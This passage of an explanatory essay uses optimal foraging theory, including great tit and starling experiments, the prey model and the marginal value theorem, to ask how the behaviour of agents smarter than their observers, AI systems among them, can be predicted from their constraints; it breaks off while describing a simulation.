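# Predicting a smarter agent from its constraints: lessons from foraging animals and AI systems

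## How constraints can predict behavior without a model of thought

Behavioral ecology studies how an animal's behavior helps it survive and reproduce in its environment. Since the 1960s, behavioral ecologists have predicted what animals will eat, where they will look for food and how long they will forage. They base these predictions on measurable quantities, such as how much energy a food item holds, how long it takes to find and swallow, and how far away the next bush is. Their calculations don't include what the animal thinks. People who work with artificial intelligence seem to face a similar problem, because they have to anticipate systems whose reasoning they can't follow and which outperform them at a growing number of tasks. Whether the ecologists' method also works for AI depends largely on what exactly it predicts.

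There is a short argument that nothing of the kind could work. Deep Blue was the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue, just by making those moves, so a weaker player cannot know them. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, applies the point to programmers: whoever writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its exact moves unaided. The same goes for other tasks. If you could foresee every move of a smarter agent, you would be as capable as it is. And yet ecologists predict animals every field season without so much as a sketch of the animal's mind. (They are cleverer than the animals, of course, and that turns out to matter.)

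### Origins

In *This Week's Citation Classic*, the zoologist Eric Pianka (1988) recalled, "Foraging theory literally did not exist in 1965." He had gone to Princeton to work with the ecologist Robert MacArthur, and they spent the fall and winter of 1965–66 discussing the benefits and drawbacks of different ways of feeding. The *American Naturalist* published their paper in 1966, back to back with one by J. M. Emlen on time, energy and food preferences. Pianka gives MacArthur nearly all the credit and says his own main contribution was the table that summarized the results.

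Ecologists had long asked how animals look for and select food, but according to *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory*, the 1966 papers were the first to ask how animals *should* do it. An answer to that question can also serve as a prediction of what they will do. MacArthur and Pianka reasoned, for instance, that an animal that rarely finds food can't be as selective as one surrounded by good food, so diets should broaden when food is scarce. In 1976 Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem, which gives the best moment to leave a patch of food that is running out. By 1977, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov were able to review a decade of such models in *Optimal foraging*, covering which foods an animal should take, which patches it should visit, how it should divide its time among them, and how it should move.

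MacArthur and Pianka, quoted by the philosophers of biology Huneman and Martens, noted a "close parallel between the development of theories in economics and population biology." An economist uses prices, a budget and an assumption about what a shopper wants to predict what the shopper will buy, and an ecologist's model has much the same parts.

### Decision, currency and constraints

An *optimality model* predicts that an agent will make the choice that does best within its limits. Stephens (1990), in *Foraging Theory*, divides the assumptions of such a model into three kinds. The *decision* is what the animal controls. The *currency* is the quantity the modeler assumes the animal maximizes. The *constraints* are the limits on what the animal can do, set by time, energy, its body, its information or its surroundings.

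*Optimal Foraging Theory* (Pyke, 2019) gives the example of a hummingbird deciding how long to stay at a flower. Nectar comes quickly at first, then more slowly as the bird drains the flower. The usual currency is the net rate of energy intake, which is the energy gained minus the energy spent, per minute. The constraints include the flying time to the next flower, the speed at which a flower empties, and the bird's inability to drink from one flower while flying to another. From these, the modeler calculates which length of stay yields the most net energy per minute and predicts that the bird will stay that long.

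The basic foraging models assume a completely informed forager, one that behaves as if it knew how rich the flowers are and how far apart they are. They also need a list of food types, which depends partly on what the animal can distinguish. As Stephens points out, these types need not match biological species. Two insect species that look alike may be a single type to a bird, and small and large caterpillars of one species may be two. The model therefore includes a little psychology, as a limit on what the animal can tell apart, but the modeler still needs no account of how the animal processes what it perceives.

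### Why natural selection is supposed to justify the currency

Ecologists use natural selection to explain why a hummingbird would maximize energy per minute, or anything else. Animals differ in how they forage, and their offspring inherit some of these differences. Better foragers leave more young, so over many generations the population comes to consist of animals that forage about as well as their constraints allow. *Optimality models in behavioural biology*, by McNamara, Houston and Collins, starts from the premise that selection results in organisms that are good at surviving and reproducing.

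Selection favors *fitness*, an individual's contribution to the next generation. Ecologists can rarely measure how a bird's fitness depends on the seconds it spends at a flower, so they measure a stand-in, usually energy. They assume that a bird that gets more energy in less time will raise more young.

This argument can fail in several ways. Selection may not have had enough time to optimize the trait. The philosophical paper *Optimality Explanations* notes that the argument also assumes selection is strong enough to overcome other influences on the trait, such as drift (random change in how common a gene is). The currency can also be the wrong stand-in for reproductive success. Pyke thinks net energy intake is a reasonable currency for an animal that drinks nectar, does little else while feeding and has no predators to worry about. He thinks it is much less reasonable for an animal whose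 foods differ in nutrients or contain toxins, or whose best feeding ground is also where it is likely to be eaten. Selection gives ecologists reason to expect that animals maximize something connected with offspring, but the specific currency in a foraging model is a hypothesis they have to test.

### A bound and a point prediction

Constraints and currency do different jobs, and a small invented example keeps them apart. An animal can feed for 10 hours a day and has two foods. A kilogram of leaves takes it 2 hours to gather and eat; a kilogram of fruit takes 5. If it eats *L* kilograms of leaves and *F* kilograms of fruit in a day, then

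2*L* + 5*F* ≤ 10.

All the combinations that satisfy this constraint, with neither amount below zero, make up the *feasible set*. The animal can have 5 kilograms of leaves and no fruit, 2 kilograms of fruit and no leaves, 2.5 kilograms of leaves and 1 of fruit, or no food at all. It cannot have 4 kilograms of leaves and 1 of fruit, because that would take 13 hours. A statement about what an agent cannot do or exceed is a *bound*. This bound follows from the constraint alone, so it holds however intelligent the animal is and whatever it wants.

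Which combination will the animal choose? The 10 hours leave that entirely open. Suppose that a kilogram of leaves contains 3 megajoules of energy and 40 grams of protein, and a kilogram of fruit 10 megajoules and 10 grams. The answer then depends on the currency:

| Assumed currency | Predicted day | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per day | 2 kg of fruit, no leaves | 20 megajoules, against 15 from leaves alone |
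| Protein per day | 5 kg of leaves, no fruit | 200 grams, against 20 from fruit alone |
| Hours left for hiding, once it has eaten 12 megajoules | 1.2 kg of fruit, then stop | 6 hours of feeding, against 8 on leaves alone |

A *point prediction* is a statement of which action in the feasible set the agent will take. These three point predictions are completely different, even though the animal's constraints are the same in all three.

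A point prediction can fail because the currency is wrong, because a constraint is wrong, or because the animal does not maximize anything very consistently. A bound can fail only if the constraint is wrong. That does happen. The animal might learn to feed by moonlight or to strip a branch in half the time, and a cleverer animal is more likely to find such a way around the constraint. A bound may also leave out what one wanted to know. From the 10-hour limit, a farmer with an orchard can learn that each animal will eat at most 2 kilograms of his fruit a day, but not whether it will eat any.

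Chess also limits what a player can do. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do in a game, but knows that it will not knock over the board.

A *qualitative prediction* lies between the two and gives the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose fruit becomes scarcer, so that a kilogram takes 7 hours instead of 5. Fruit now yields about 1.4 megajoules an hour and leaves still yield 1.5, so an energy maximizer should switch to leaves. The exact switching point depends on every figure in the example. The prediction that the animal should eat less fruit as fruit gets harder to find would hold despite quite large errors in the figures, though it still requires some idea of what the animal is after.

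The example also shows how ecologists partly get around the Deep Blue argument. Whoever filled in the table had to solve the animal's problem first. An ecologist can predict where an energy maximizer will feed because she has time to calculate which food is the best source of energy, and can do so at least as well as the animal. If an agent faces a problem that people cannot solve, they may know its currency and constraints exactly and still have no point prediction, unless a computer does the maximizing for them. The bound avoids this difficulty because people can see that 13 hours do not fit into 10 without being good at foraging.

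### How well the predictions have done

Even for animals, exact point predictions have a modest record. Stephens reports that he and John Krebs reviewed 125 foraging studies and found 11 unambiguous quantitative fits, taking each study's own interpretation at face value. Comparing 11 with 125 is a little unfair, because about 64 percent of the studies did not set out to test quantitative predictions. But even if all 11 fits came from the remaining 45 or so studies, only about one in four of those would have succeeded.

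Predictions about the direction of change were much more accurate. Foragers do tend to prefer food that gives more energy for the time it takes, and to stay longer in a patch when the next one is farther away. Stephens thinks this is because both trends should appear under a wide range of assumptions, as modelers had shown, whereas some of the failed predictions no longer hold once a model lets the animal's choices vary a little. He concludes cautiously that foraging animals tend to choose "more food in less time," without insisting on a particular formula for combining food and time.

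Pyke, writing almost thirty years later, also finds that the theory predicts the direction of a change reasonably well but the numbers less well. When a numerical prediction is wrong, ecologists usually revise an assumption and test again. Pyke calls this standard scientific practice, though some critics have complained that enough revision would make an optimality model impossible to refute.

### Explaining behavior from the outside

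A bird leaves a bush that still has caterpillars in it. One explanation is that the bird believes the next bush has more. A neuroscientist would look for the cells whose firing set off the flight. An ecologist would say that staying would have lowered the bird's food intake over the day, and that birds which habitually stayed too long left fewer young. All three explanations could be true. In 1963 the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen (ethology is the biological study of animal behavior) distinguished four questions about any behavior: what mechanism produces it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to fitness, and how it evolved. Optimality models address the question about fitness. Huneman and Martens point out that biologists can call decisions rational even in species with hardly any cognition, so long as they define rationality by the outcome of the behavior and not by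 the animal's reasons.

The patch model uses an abstract mathematical condition to specify the best moment for a bird to leave a patch. Stephens warns against mistaking this for an account of how the bird decides. Nothing in the model implies that the bird checks the condition, and it may use something much cruder, such as the time since its last caterpillar. A crude rule that comes close to the best choice in the animal's usual surroundings is called a *rule of thumb*. In unusual surroundings the rule may serve the bird badly, and an ecologist who knows the optimum but not the mechanism will not predict this.

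Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed studying machines this way in *Machine Behaviour* (*Nature*, 2019), which called for a broad research program on how AI systems behave. According to Quanta Magazine's *Iyad Rahwan Is the Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tinbergen's four questions directly inspired the proposal, and Rahwan arrived at the idea partly by wondering why his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behavior, wasn't also studying online bots.

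Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian also argue in Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline* that researchers should observe machines and experiment on them "without necessarily appealing to the machine's internal mechanisms," as ecologists do with animals. They favor this approach because the internal states of a neural network are hard to interpret, companies keep their algorithms secret, and some behavior appears only once a system interacts with the world and other agents. They warn that machines may behave quite unlike any animal, so researchers who use methods from animal research shouldn't assume that machines are like animals.

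Predicting an agent's behavior from its constraints requires more than observing it from the outside. An optimality model needs a currency, the quantity the agent is assumed to optimize. Natural selection is the reason to expect one in an animal, but it did not shape computer programs, so for a machine the reason has to come from how people built and trained it.

One candidate is *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the results. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make the actions that earned reward more likely. Reward looks like a ready-made currency because the engineers chose it and can read its value, but this doesn't establish that the system keeps maximizing it after training.

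A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A *language-model agent* is a language model that takes actions in an environment over many steps. The model writes an action, such as a search or a command, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. The agent's currency is harder to name because its behavior may come from the text it learned from, later reinforcement learning, and the instructions it is given.

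Four questions apply to any attempt to predict what a bird or a program will do. Which constraints did the researchers know, and how did they know them? What currency did they assume, if any? Did they predict a point value, a direction or a bound? And what did the bird or program do?

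## Which prey a great tit accepts

The great tit is a small songbird that eats insects, and it comes across more kinds of prey than are worth its time. Ecologists use an optimality model, the *prey model*, to predict which food items a forager should accept and which it should pass by. Researchers have tested the model under unusually good conditions, because in a laboratory they can control what food a bird meets and how often.

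### How the model works

The model divides foraging into searching and *handling*, which the bird can't do at the same time. Handling lasts from when the bird goes for an item until it has eaten it and can search again. Each type of prey has three values: the net energy in one item (*e*), the time it takes to handle (*h*), and the encounter rate (λ), the number of items of that type the bird meets per second of searching. The currency is the long-run average rate of energy intake. Stephens lists the remaining assumptions: prey turn up one at a time and at random, the bird recognizes each type on sight, ignoring an item takes no time or energy, and the bird already knows the three values for every type.

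Suppose there are two types of prey. Type 1 gives 10 units of energy and takes 5 seconds to handle, while type 2 gives 4 units and takes 4 seconds. An item's *profitability* is its energy divided by its handling time, so type 1 has a profitability of 2 units per second and type 2 has a profitability of 1. The bird should take every type 1 item it finds, because it can't earn more than 2 units per second by foraging any other way.

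Type 2 is harder to decide. In one second of searching, the bird meets λ₁ items of type 1. They bring in λ₁*e*₁ units and take λ₁*h*₁ seconds to handle, so a bird that ignores type 2 earns, per second overall,

*R*₁ = λ₁*e*₁ / (1 + λ₁*h*₁).

When this bird meets an item of type 2, it can spend *h*₂ seconds gaining *e*₂ units, or it can carry on as before and earn *R*₁ in each of those seconds. It should therefore accept type 2 only if

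*e*₂/*h*₂ > *R*₁.

Solving for λ₁ gives the encounter rate at which the bird should stop accepting type 2. The formula, which appears in Křivan (2010), in *Evolutionary stability of optimal foraging*, in a slightly different notation, is

λ₁* = *e*₂ / (*e*₁*h*₂ − *e*₂*h*₁).

In the example this is 4 / (40 − 20) = 0.2 encounters per second of searching. If the bird meets type 1 more than once every five seconds of searching, it should ignore type 2.

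The encounter rate with type 2 does not appear in the formula at all. This is the model's least intuitive prediction, and some figures help to make it believable:

| Type 1 met per second | Type 2 met per second | Intake if the bird ignores type 2 | Intake if it takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.33 | 1.29 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 1.33 | 1.04 |

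Making type 2 fifty times as common changes how much the bird gains or loses by eating it, but not whether the bird should eat it. The intake rate from taking everything is an average of *R*₁ and type 2's profitability, weighted by the time the bird spends on each. If type 2's profitability is below *R*₁, eating any of it lowers the average, and eating more lowers it further. A bird should therefore ignore small worms, however common they are, if large ones come along often enough.

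The same averaging explains why the model predicts that a bird will take either every item of type 2 it meets or none: if one is worth taking, they all are. Ecologists call this the *zero-one rule*, because the best probability of accepting a given type is either 0 or 1. The exception is a bird exactly at the threshold, which does equally well whatever share of type 2 it takes.

The calculation also shows that when type 1 prey arrive 0.4 times a second, no diet can yield more than 1.33 units a second on average, whatever the bird wants. This bound assumes that prey arrive at random. A bird that could foresee the order of arrival would beat it by eating a small item whenever it knew that no large one was due for a while.

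### Mealworms on a conveyor belt

Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the great tit (Parus major)*, tested the model by offering five captive great tits a profitable and an unprofitable type of prey, both made from mealworms, on a moving belt. The belt let the experimenters vary how often each type came past, and the birds could not run down the supply by eating. John Krebs recalled in an interview (Sridhar, 2017, *Revisiting Krebs et al. 1977*) that he had caught four of the birds in Wytham Woods and raised the fifth by hand. Jonathan Erichsen had designed the belt for another purpose. Eric Charnov, who also devised the marginal value theorem, did the modelling.

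These experimenters set how often the birds met each kind of prey, which an ecologist watching wild birds has to estimate. They still had to assume that the birds were maximizing energy gained per unit of time, but this was a fairly safe assumption for caged birds with no predators around and only mealworms to choose from.

When both types of prey were rare, the birds took whatever came. When the profitable type became more frequent, they began to ignore the other, regardless of how often it came past. This matched the model's least intuitive prediction. The zero-one rule fit the results less well, because the birds did not switch from accepting everything to being selective in a single step. Krebs and colleagues suggested that the birds were sampling, spending some time on the poorer prey to find out how common and how profitable each type was. A bird that already knew these things, as the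 model assumes, would have no reason to sample. Krebs and colleagues conceded in the 1977 paper that nobody could tell deliberate sampling from mistakes without a model of how a bird ought to sample. Krebs told Sridhar that such a model did follow.

Twenty-six years later, Berec, Krivan and Berec (2003), in *Are great tits (Parus major) really optimal foragers?*, repeated the experiment with the two prey types presented in random order, at four different encounter rates. In some earlier experiments the birds could have predicted which type was coming next. This breaks the model's assumption that prey arrive at random and changes the problem the bird has to solve.

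When the birds met the more profitable type of prey, they ate it in 95 percent of cases. The model predicts that a bird should take everything when it meets this type less often than the critical rate, and in 77 percent of cases the birds' behavior was statistically indistinguishable from doing so. Above the critical rate, a bird should ignore the less profitable type completely, but none ever did. In 67 percent of cases their behavior was statistically distinguishable from taking everything, though a bird could meet that standard while still eating most of the less profitable items it met.

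The model was again right about the direction, since the birds tended to be choosier on the correct side of the threshold. But it failed to predict exactly what a bird would do with the next poor mealworm. Krebs said in the interview that he had no reason to doubt the 1977 results, but he acknowledged that the later team could not repeat them "in toto" and that other researchers had corrected the theory in 1981.

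### Why the birds don't switch all at once

Stephens showed in 1985 that the zero-one rule fails if a model allows any variance in the animal's choices. If a bird accepts poor items with probability *p*, the variance of that choice is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero only when *p* is exactly 0 or 1. A bird whose choices vary at all must therefore accept some items of a type and reject others, which ecologists call a *partial preference*.

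Suppose a bird follows the rule perfectly but misjudges how often it encounters type 1 prey, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.05 encounters a second. It makes a new estimate each time it meets a poor item. At a true rate of 0.15 encounters a second, it will accept about 84 percent of the poor items, at 0.2 half of them, at 0.25 about 16 percent, and at 0.3 about 2 percent. The bird still becomes choosier as type 1 prey becomes more common, but its errors make the change gradual instead of abrupt.

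Mistakes near the threshold also reduce intake very little. If the bird in the example meets 0.22 items of type 1 and 0.2 items of type 2 a second, it should ignore type 2. Taking every item instead lowers its intake from 1.05 to 1.03 units a second, a loss of little more than 1 percent. Natural selection would presumably not easily eliminate birds that make this mistake.

Ecologists have proposed many other reasons for partial preferences. Křivan lists misidentified prey, sampling, camouflage, poor estimates of encounter rates, limited memory and limited knowledge of the surroundings. He adds one that doesn't depend on the animal's shortcomings: when many animals compete for the better prey, they reduce its supply, and this feedback alone can make it best for the population to take the poorer prey some of the time. Competition can't explain the great tits' behavior, since each had a belt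 to itself. With so many explanations available after the fact, it is understandable that critics have suspected the theory is untestable.

An explanation can meet that suspicion by yielding a new prediction. In *Lagging partial preference for cryptic prey*, Getty and Krebs derived one for camouflaged prey by treating the bird's task as a signal detection problem, in which an observer must decide whether a faint signal is present and will sometimes miss a real one or respond to a false one. The optimal behavior is then a partial preference, in which the probability of attack rises or falls with the relative frequency of the prey. When Getty and Krebs changed the frequencies unpredictably, their great tits adjusted in the predicted directions but lagged behind. The birds' behavior would have suited the average conditions over several hours, reaching back into the previous day. Predicting such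 a bird would therefore require knowing its recent history as well as what is in front of it.

Whether this matters depends on what the prediction is for. Ecologists had hoped to use foraging theory to build models of whole populations. A predator that drops a prey type from its diet when that type is scarce gives the prey a chance to recover, so a sharp change of diet might keep predator and prey numbers stable. Berec and colleagues calculated that their birds changed diet too slowly to have this effect, so predicting the direction of the change correctly was not enough for modeling populations.

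### Gray, Schoener and the obvious prediction

The great tit results are fairly typical of the 125 studies that Stephens and Krebs tabulated, few of which found a clear numerical fit to the predictions. For the patch model alone, Nonacs (2001) found that animals departed from the predicted optimum in 23 of 26 studies.

Ecologists disagreed about how to judge such a record. In 1977 Pyke and colleagues judged that the data supported the simple models "reasonably well," but expected the models to need much modification. Ten years later, a collection of papers on foraging opened with two reviews that reached opposite conclusions. Thomas Schoener wrote that tests had often verified the theory and that ecologists should therefore pursue it further. Russell Gray thought that foraging models, like all other optimality models, were dismal failures that could be said to "weigh like a nightmare on the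 brain of the living."

They disagreed less about the facts than this suggests. In Gray's own tabulation, animals preferred the more profitable prey in over 75 percent of the relevant studies, but he dismissed this result because he considered the prediction trivially obvious. Even a sympathetic mathematician wrote, in *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory*, that it was not surprising that this prediction, the most frequently tested of all, usually succeeded. Schoener replied that the prediction can't have been so obvious, since before foraging theory ecologists had mainly argued about whether animals were selective at all.

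Schoener seems right about the history. But a prediction that anyone could now make without the model tells us little about whether the model is useful. Predictions that common sense would get wrong are a better test, and the best candidate is that the abundance of the poorer prey should not affect whether the bird accepts it. Stephens describes the results for this prediction as mixed at face value, although he thinks the better studies tend to support it. The zero-one rule is just as distinctive, and researchers have consistently rejected it.

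Stephens agrees more with Schoener than with Gray, and points out that Gray did not review tests of the patch model, which include the theory's most consistent success. Green still makes a milder version of Gray's complaint in *The Future of Optimal Foraging Theory*. Green writes that the approach helped to organize observations that people might have made anyway, but that the ideas under test "were not very interesting in themselves," and interest eventually declined.

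### Prey that can flee

A mealworm on a belt does nothing to avoid the bird. Andrew Sih and Bent Christensen reviewed the published tests of the prey model in 2001 and found that it predicts diets fairly well when the prey are immobile, but badly when the prey can move.

Mussels are almost completely immobile prey. *The Effects of a Competitor on the Foraging Behaviour of the Shore Crab* describes a classic experiment by Elner and Hughes in which crabs with an unlimited supply of mussels chose sizes close to the predicted optimum. As mussels of those sizes ran out, the crabs moved on to less valuable ones, both larger and smaller. Even prey that can move may count as immobile if it rarely escapes. Cicadas can fly, but they rely on camouflage and rarely escape the large wasps that hunt them. *Near-Optimal Foraging in the Pacific Cicada Killer* therefore treats them as essentially immobile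 and predicts that the wasps' choices will fit an optimality model better.

*Increasing availability of palatable prey induces predator-dependence* (Hossie, Chan and Murray, 2021) summarizes two explanations that Sih and Christensen gave for the failures. The first is that researchers often mismeasure a constraint, handling time, by timing it from the moment of capture and leaving out the chase. Suppose that type 1 in the earlier example takes 10 seconds to run down before the 5 seconds of eating. Its profitability is then 10 units in 15 seconds, or 0.67 units a second, which is less than type 2's. A researcher who timed only the eating would predict that the predator should sometimes ignore type 2, when it should always take it.

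The second explanation is that what a predator eats depends on what it can catch as well as what it prefers. If it attacks two kinds of prey equally often but catches nine in ten of one and one in ten of the other, its stomach contents will look like evidence of a strong preference that it doesn't have. Stephens similarly points out that an animal's diet depends on which prey it meets and which of those it attacks, and that the prey model covers only the attacks. An animal can also change which prey it meets by moving to another part of its habitat or by looking up instead of down.

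Both explanations concern the basic model's assumption that an item's energy, handling time and encounter rate are fixed, whatever the forager chooses. This is true on a belt, but prey in a meadow may respond to being hunted. In *Predators feeding on behaviourally responsive prey*, Lima, Mitchell and Roth (2003) observed that researchers had traditionally studied predators and prey as if "only one party" were "actually allowed to behave." In their version of the prey model, prey can stop feeding to look around, which makes them more likely to notice an attack and escape. The more a predator in this model concentrates on one type of prey, the more vigilant that type becomes.

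The simplest effect is to raise the threshold. If half of the type 1 prey in the example notice the predator and get away at once, the predator should keep eating type 2 as well until it meets 0.4 type 1 prey a second, twice the original threshold. At encounter rates between 0.2 and 0.4 a second, an ecologist who measured energy, handling time and encounter rate perfectly but ignored escapes would wrongly predict that the predator eats only type 1.

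Lima and colleagues found that partial preferences can be optimal under a wide range of conditions if the predator also has to stalk its prey and loses that time whenever the prey spots it. The predator may even benefit from always preferring the type that is inherently less profitable. By spreading its attacks over both types, it can keep either from becoming too wary, which they call "managing" the prey. The great tits' partial preferences lowered their intake according to the classical model, but a predator that has to manage its prey could be making a mistake if it followed the zero-one rule.

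Hossie and colleagues ran an experiment with prey that could escape. They put dragonfly nymphs, which are aquatic predators, in tanks with tadpoles of two species. Leopard frog tadpoles are palatable but hard to catch. Toad tadpoles contain defensive chemicals, but they move more, which makes them easier to notice. In preliminary trials, the nymphs took an average of about 190 seconds to catch a toad tadpole and 450 to catch a leopard frog tadpole. The experimenters varied the number of nymphs, the total number of tadpoles and the proportion of each species.

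The nymphs' preference between the two species depended on the total number of tadpoles, not on the proportions of each species. When tadpoles were scarce, the nymphs took disproportionately many toads, and when tadpoles were plentiful, they took disproportionately many leopard frogs. This fits an earlier suggestion that predators take whatever is easiest to catch when food is scarce and become selective when it is plentiful. The experiment is only a loose test of the prey model, because the two species were about equally profitable in the preliminary trials. The nymphs in a typical tank also killed about a third of the available toad tadpoles without eating them, which the basic model does not explain.

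## When a forager leaves a patch of food

The prey model deals with one item at a time, but caterpillars, berries and nectar mostly come in clumps. Ecologists call each clump a *patch*, whether it is a bush, a pine cone or a single flower. A bird feeding in a bush usually leaves before it has eaten everything there. As with the hummingbird at its flower, food comes more and more slowly the longer the bird stays, while the next patch is still full but takes time to reach. Charnov's marginal value theorem gives the time when a forager should leave to maximize its average rate of energy intake.

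### The best moment to leave

Suppose that all patches are alike. Let *g*(*t*) be the energy a forager has gained after *t* minutes in a patch, and let τ be the number of minutes it takes to reach the next one. One cycle of travelling and feeding lasts *t* + τ minutes, so the forager's average intake is

*R*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + τ).

The average is highest where its derivative is zero, which happens when

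*g*′(*t*) = *g*(*t*) / (*t* + τ).

The left side is the rate at which the patch is yielding food at that moment. The right side is the forager's average rate over the whole cycle, including the journey. Staying another minute raises the average while the patch yields more than the average, and lowers it once the patch yields less. The forager should therefore leave when the two rates are equal.

In a patch where *g*(*t*) = 10√*t*, a forager gains 10 units of energy in the first minute, about 4 in the second and about 3 in the third. The patch's yield at any moment is 5/√*t*, and setting this equal to 10√*t* / (*t* + τ) gives *t* = τ. The best stay is therefore as long as the journey, though this is specific to the square root. If the journey takes 4 minutes, the forager should stay for 4 minutes and collect 20 units every 8 minutes, or 2.5 a minute. If the journey takes 9 minutes, it should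 stay for 9 and collect 30 units every 18 minutes, or about 1.67 a minute.

When patches differ, the forager should leave each patch when its yield falls to the average for the whole habitat. Suppose half the patches give 10√*t* and the other half give twice as much, with a 4-minute journey between any two. The best average is then 3.95 units a minute, and the forager should spend 1.6 minutes in a poor patch and 6.4 in a rich one. In the earlier example, it should have spent 4 minutes in the same poor patch. It should now leave sooner because it can do better elsewhere, so an observer who studied only that patch could not predict how long the forager would stay.

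The calculation also shows that, with identical patches and a 4-minute journey, a visit of *t* minutes yields at most 2.5 × (*t* + 4) units of energy. Over any series of visits, the forager therefore averages at most 2.5 units per minute, including travel, however cleverly it varies its stays. To do better, it would have to search faster or shorten the journey.

### Large errors that cost little

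| Minutes in the patch | Energy gained | Average intake per minute | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.00 | 80% |
| 2 | 14.1 | 2.36 | 94% |
| 4 | 20.0 | 2.50 | 100% |
| 8 | 28.3 | 2.36 | 94% |
| 16 | 40.0 | 2.00 | 80% |

A forager that stays in a patch twice as long as it should loses only about 6 percent of its intake. If it overstays by a tenth, it loses about a tenth of 1 percent. Any smooth curve is nearly level around its peak, so small errors there always make very little difference, and here even large ones reduce intake only slightly.

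Suppose an ecologist knows the currency and both constraints exactly, and also knows that the bird achieves at least 94 percent of the best possible intake. The ecologist still can't predict exactly how long the bird will stay in the patch, because any stay from 2 to 8 minutes would achieve that intake.

Staying too long reduces intake more in some patches than in others. If a patch gives a steady 5 units a minute for 4 minutes and then nothing, the best stay is again 4 minutes, but a forager that stays for 8 loses a third of its intake. Real birds may often forage under similar conditions. Dunning (1990), in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, points out that many birds search systematically and avoid ground they have already covered, so they find food at a constant rate until they finish the patch. The theorem assumes a declining rate, so Dunning considers such birds poor subjects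 for testing it.

### Great tits and starlings

Richard Cowie tested the theorem on great tits in 1977, using artificial trees in an aviary. The patches all started with the same amount of food, and Cowie varied how long it took to get from one to the next. As the theorem predicted, the birds stayed longer in each patch when the journey was longer. But their stays were longer than the predictions Cowie calculated from energy intake alone. The predictions came much closer when he also subtracted the energy the birds spent travelling and searching.

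This correction lengthens the predicted stay only if travelling uses more energy per minute than searching. If both use the same amount, subtracting it lowers the average gain per minute equally for every length of stay, so the best stay doesn't change. In the square-root example, if a minute of travel uses 1 unit more than a minute of searching, the best stay rises from 4 minutes to about 6. An ecologist who left out this difference would wrongly conclude that a bird staying for the best length of time was overstaying by half.

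Even so, *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) lists Cowie's great tits among the animals that deviated from the prediction. Their stays varied a good deal in length and were more often too long than too short.

Two experiments with starlings came closer. In the first, Alex Kacelnik trained wild parent birds to collect mealworms for their chicks from a dispenser that delivered each worm after a longer wait than the last, and varied the distance between the dispenser and the nest. In the second, Innes Cuthill had captive starlings fly back and forth between two perches a set number of times to reach a "patch," where each reward took more hops than the one before. Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990), in *Starlings exploiting patches*, report that in both experiments a model of rate maximization accurately described the average number of prey the birds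 took per visit. But travel time stayed the same within each session, so a starling that responded only to its last journey would have behaved the same as one that knew the average travel time.

Nonacs nevertheless counts the parent birds in Kacelnik's study among the animals that stayed too long more often than they left too early. He compares them with the standard theorem, but notes that a different currency, energy for the chicks' growth, predicted their behavior best. The same birds can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on which currency the reviewer uses.

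### Too long, again and again

Nonacs's survey covers 26 studies in which he could compare how long animals stayed in a patch with the theorem's quantitative prediction. The animals matched the prediction in 3 studies. In the other 23, they mostly stayed too long in 19, mostly left too early in 2, and did both about equally in 2. In seven further studies, the behavior could not have fit the prediction, but Nonacs could not tell whether the animals stayed too long or left too early. He relied on each study's own calculations.

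The errors varied widely in size. Ruddy ducks came close to the prediction, while bluegill sunfish stayed between 4 and 157 percent too long on average. Some fruit flies stayed in a tree up to 25 times as long as predicted. In the square-root patch, the worst of the sunfish averages would have reduced intake by about 10 percent, and the longest fly stays would have reduced it by about 60 percent. A flat payoff could therefore explain the sunfish's errors, but hardly those of the most extreme flies.

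A flat payoff also doesn't obviously explain why the errors tend to go the same way. Of the 21 studies in which one direction was more common, 19 showed overstaying. If both directions were equally likely, at least 19 of the 21 would show overstaying in only about one in 9,000 such surveys. The studies aren't fully independent, since several used the same species and came from the same researchers, but chance is still a poor explanation.

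The theorem's main qualitative prediction has fared far better. In almost every test, animals stayed longer when the next patch was farther away. But this is weak evidence for the theorem in particular because, as Stephens noted, the trend follows from a wide range of assumptions. A longer journey lowers the average rate of energy gain for every possible stay, since the forager gains the same energy over more time, so the best attainable average falls too. The patch's yield then takes longer to decline to that average. This reasoning requires only that travelling brings in no food and that patches give diminishing returns, whatever the exact shape of the curve.

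A forager can follow the wrong rule and still show the right trend. If it leaves only when the patch's yield has dropped to three-quarters of the forager's own average intake, then on the square-root curve it always stays twice as long as it should, 8 minutes after a 4-minute journey and 18 after a 9-minute one. Because it still stays longer after longer journeys, it would pass every qualitative test despite failing every quantitative one. Real animals sometimes show the trend where the theorem doesn't predict it. In one experiment on Nonacs's list, the length of the journey affected how long blue jays stayed in empty patches.

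### Predators, reserves and mates

Nonacs argues that if animals were merely imprecise, their errors should be random, so a consistent error suggests that the model lacks something fundamental. He identifies two omissions. The theorem assumes that the animal only looks for food, whereas real foragers also watch for predators and may look for mates. It also assumes that all foragers are alike, although a starving bird and a fat one have different things to lose. Ecologists call behavior that varies with an animal's internal condition, such as its energy reserves, *state-dependent*.

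Nonacs built a simulated world to see what difference the omissions make. Each patch has 20 hiding places, with food in 12 of them if the patch is rich, 8 if it is medium and 4 if it is poor. The forager searches one place at random in each time step. An item of food gives it 5 units of energy, staying alive uses 1 unit per step, and changing patches uses 1 more. The forager can store up to 50 units and starves at zero.

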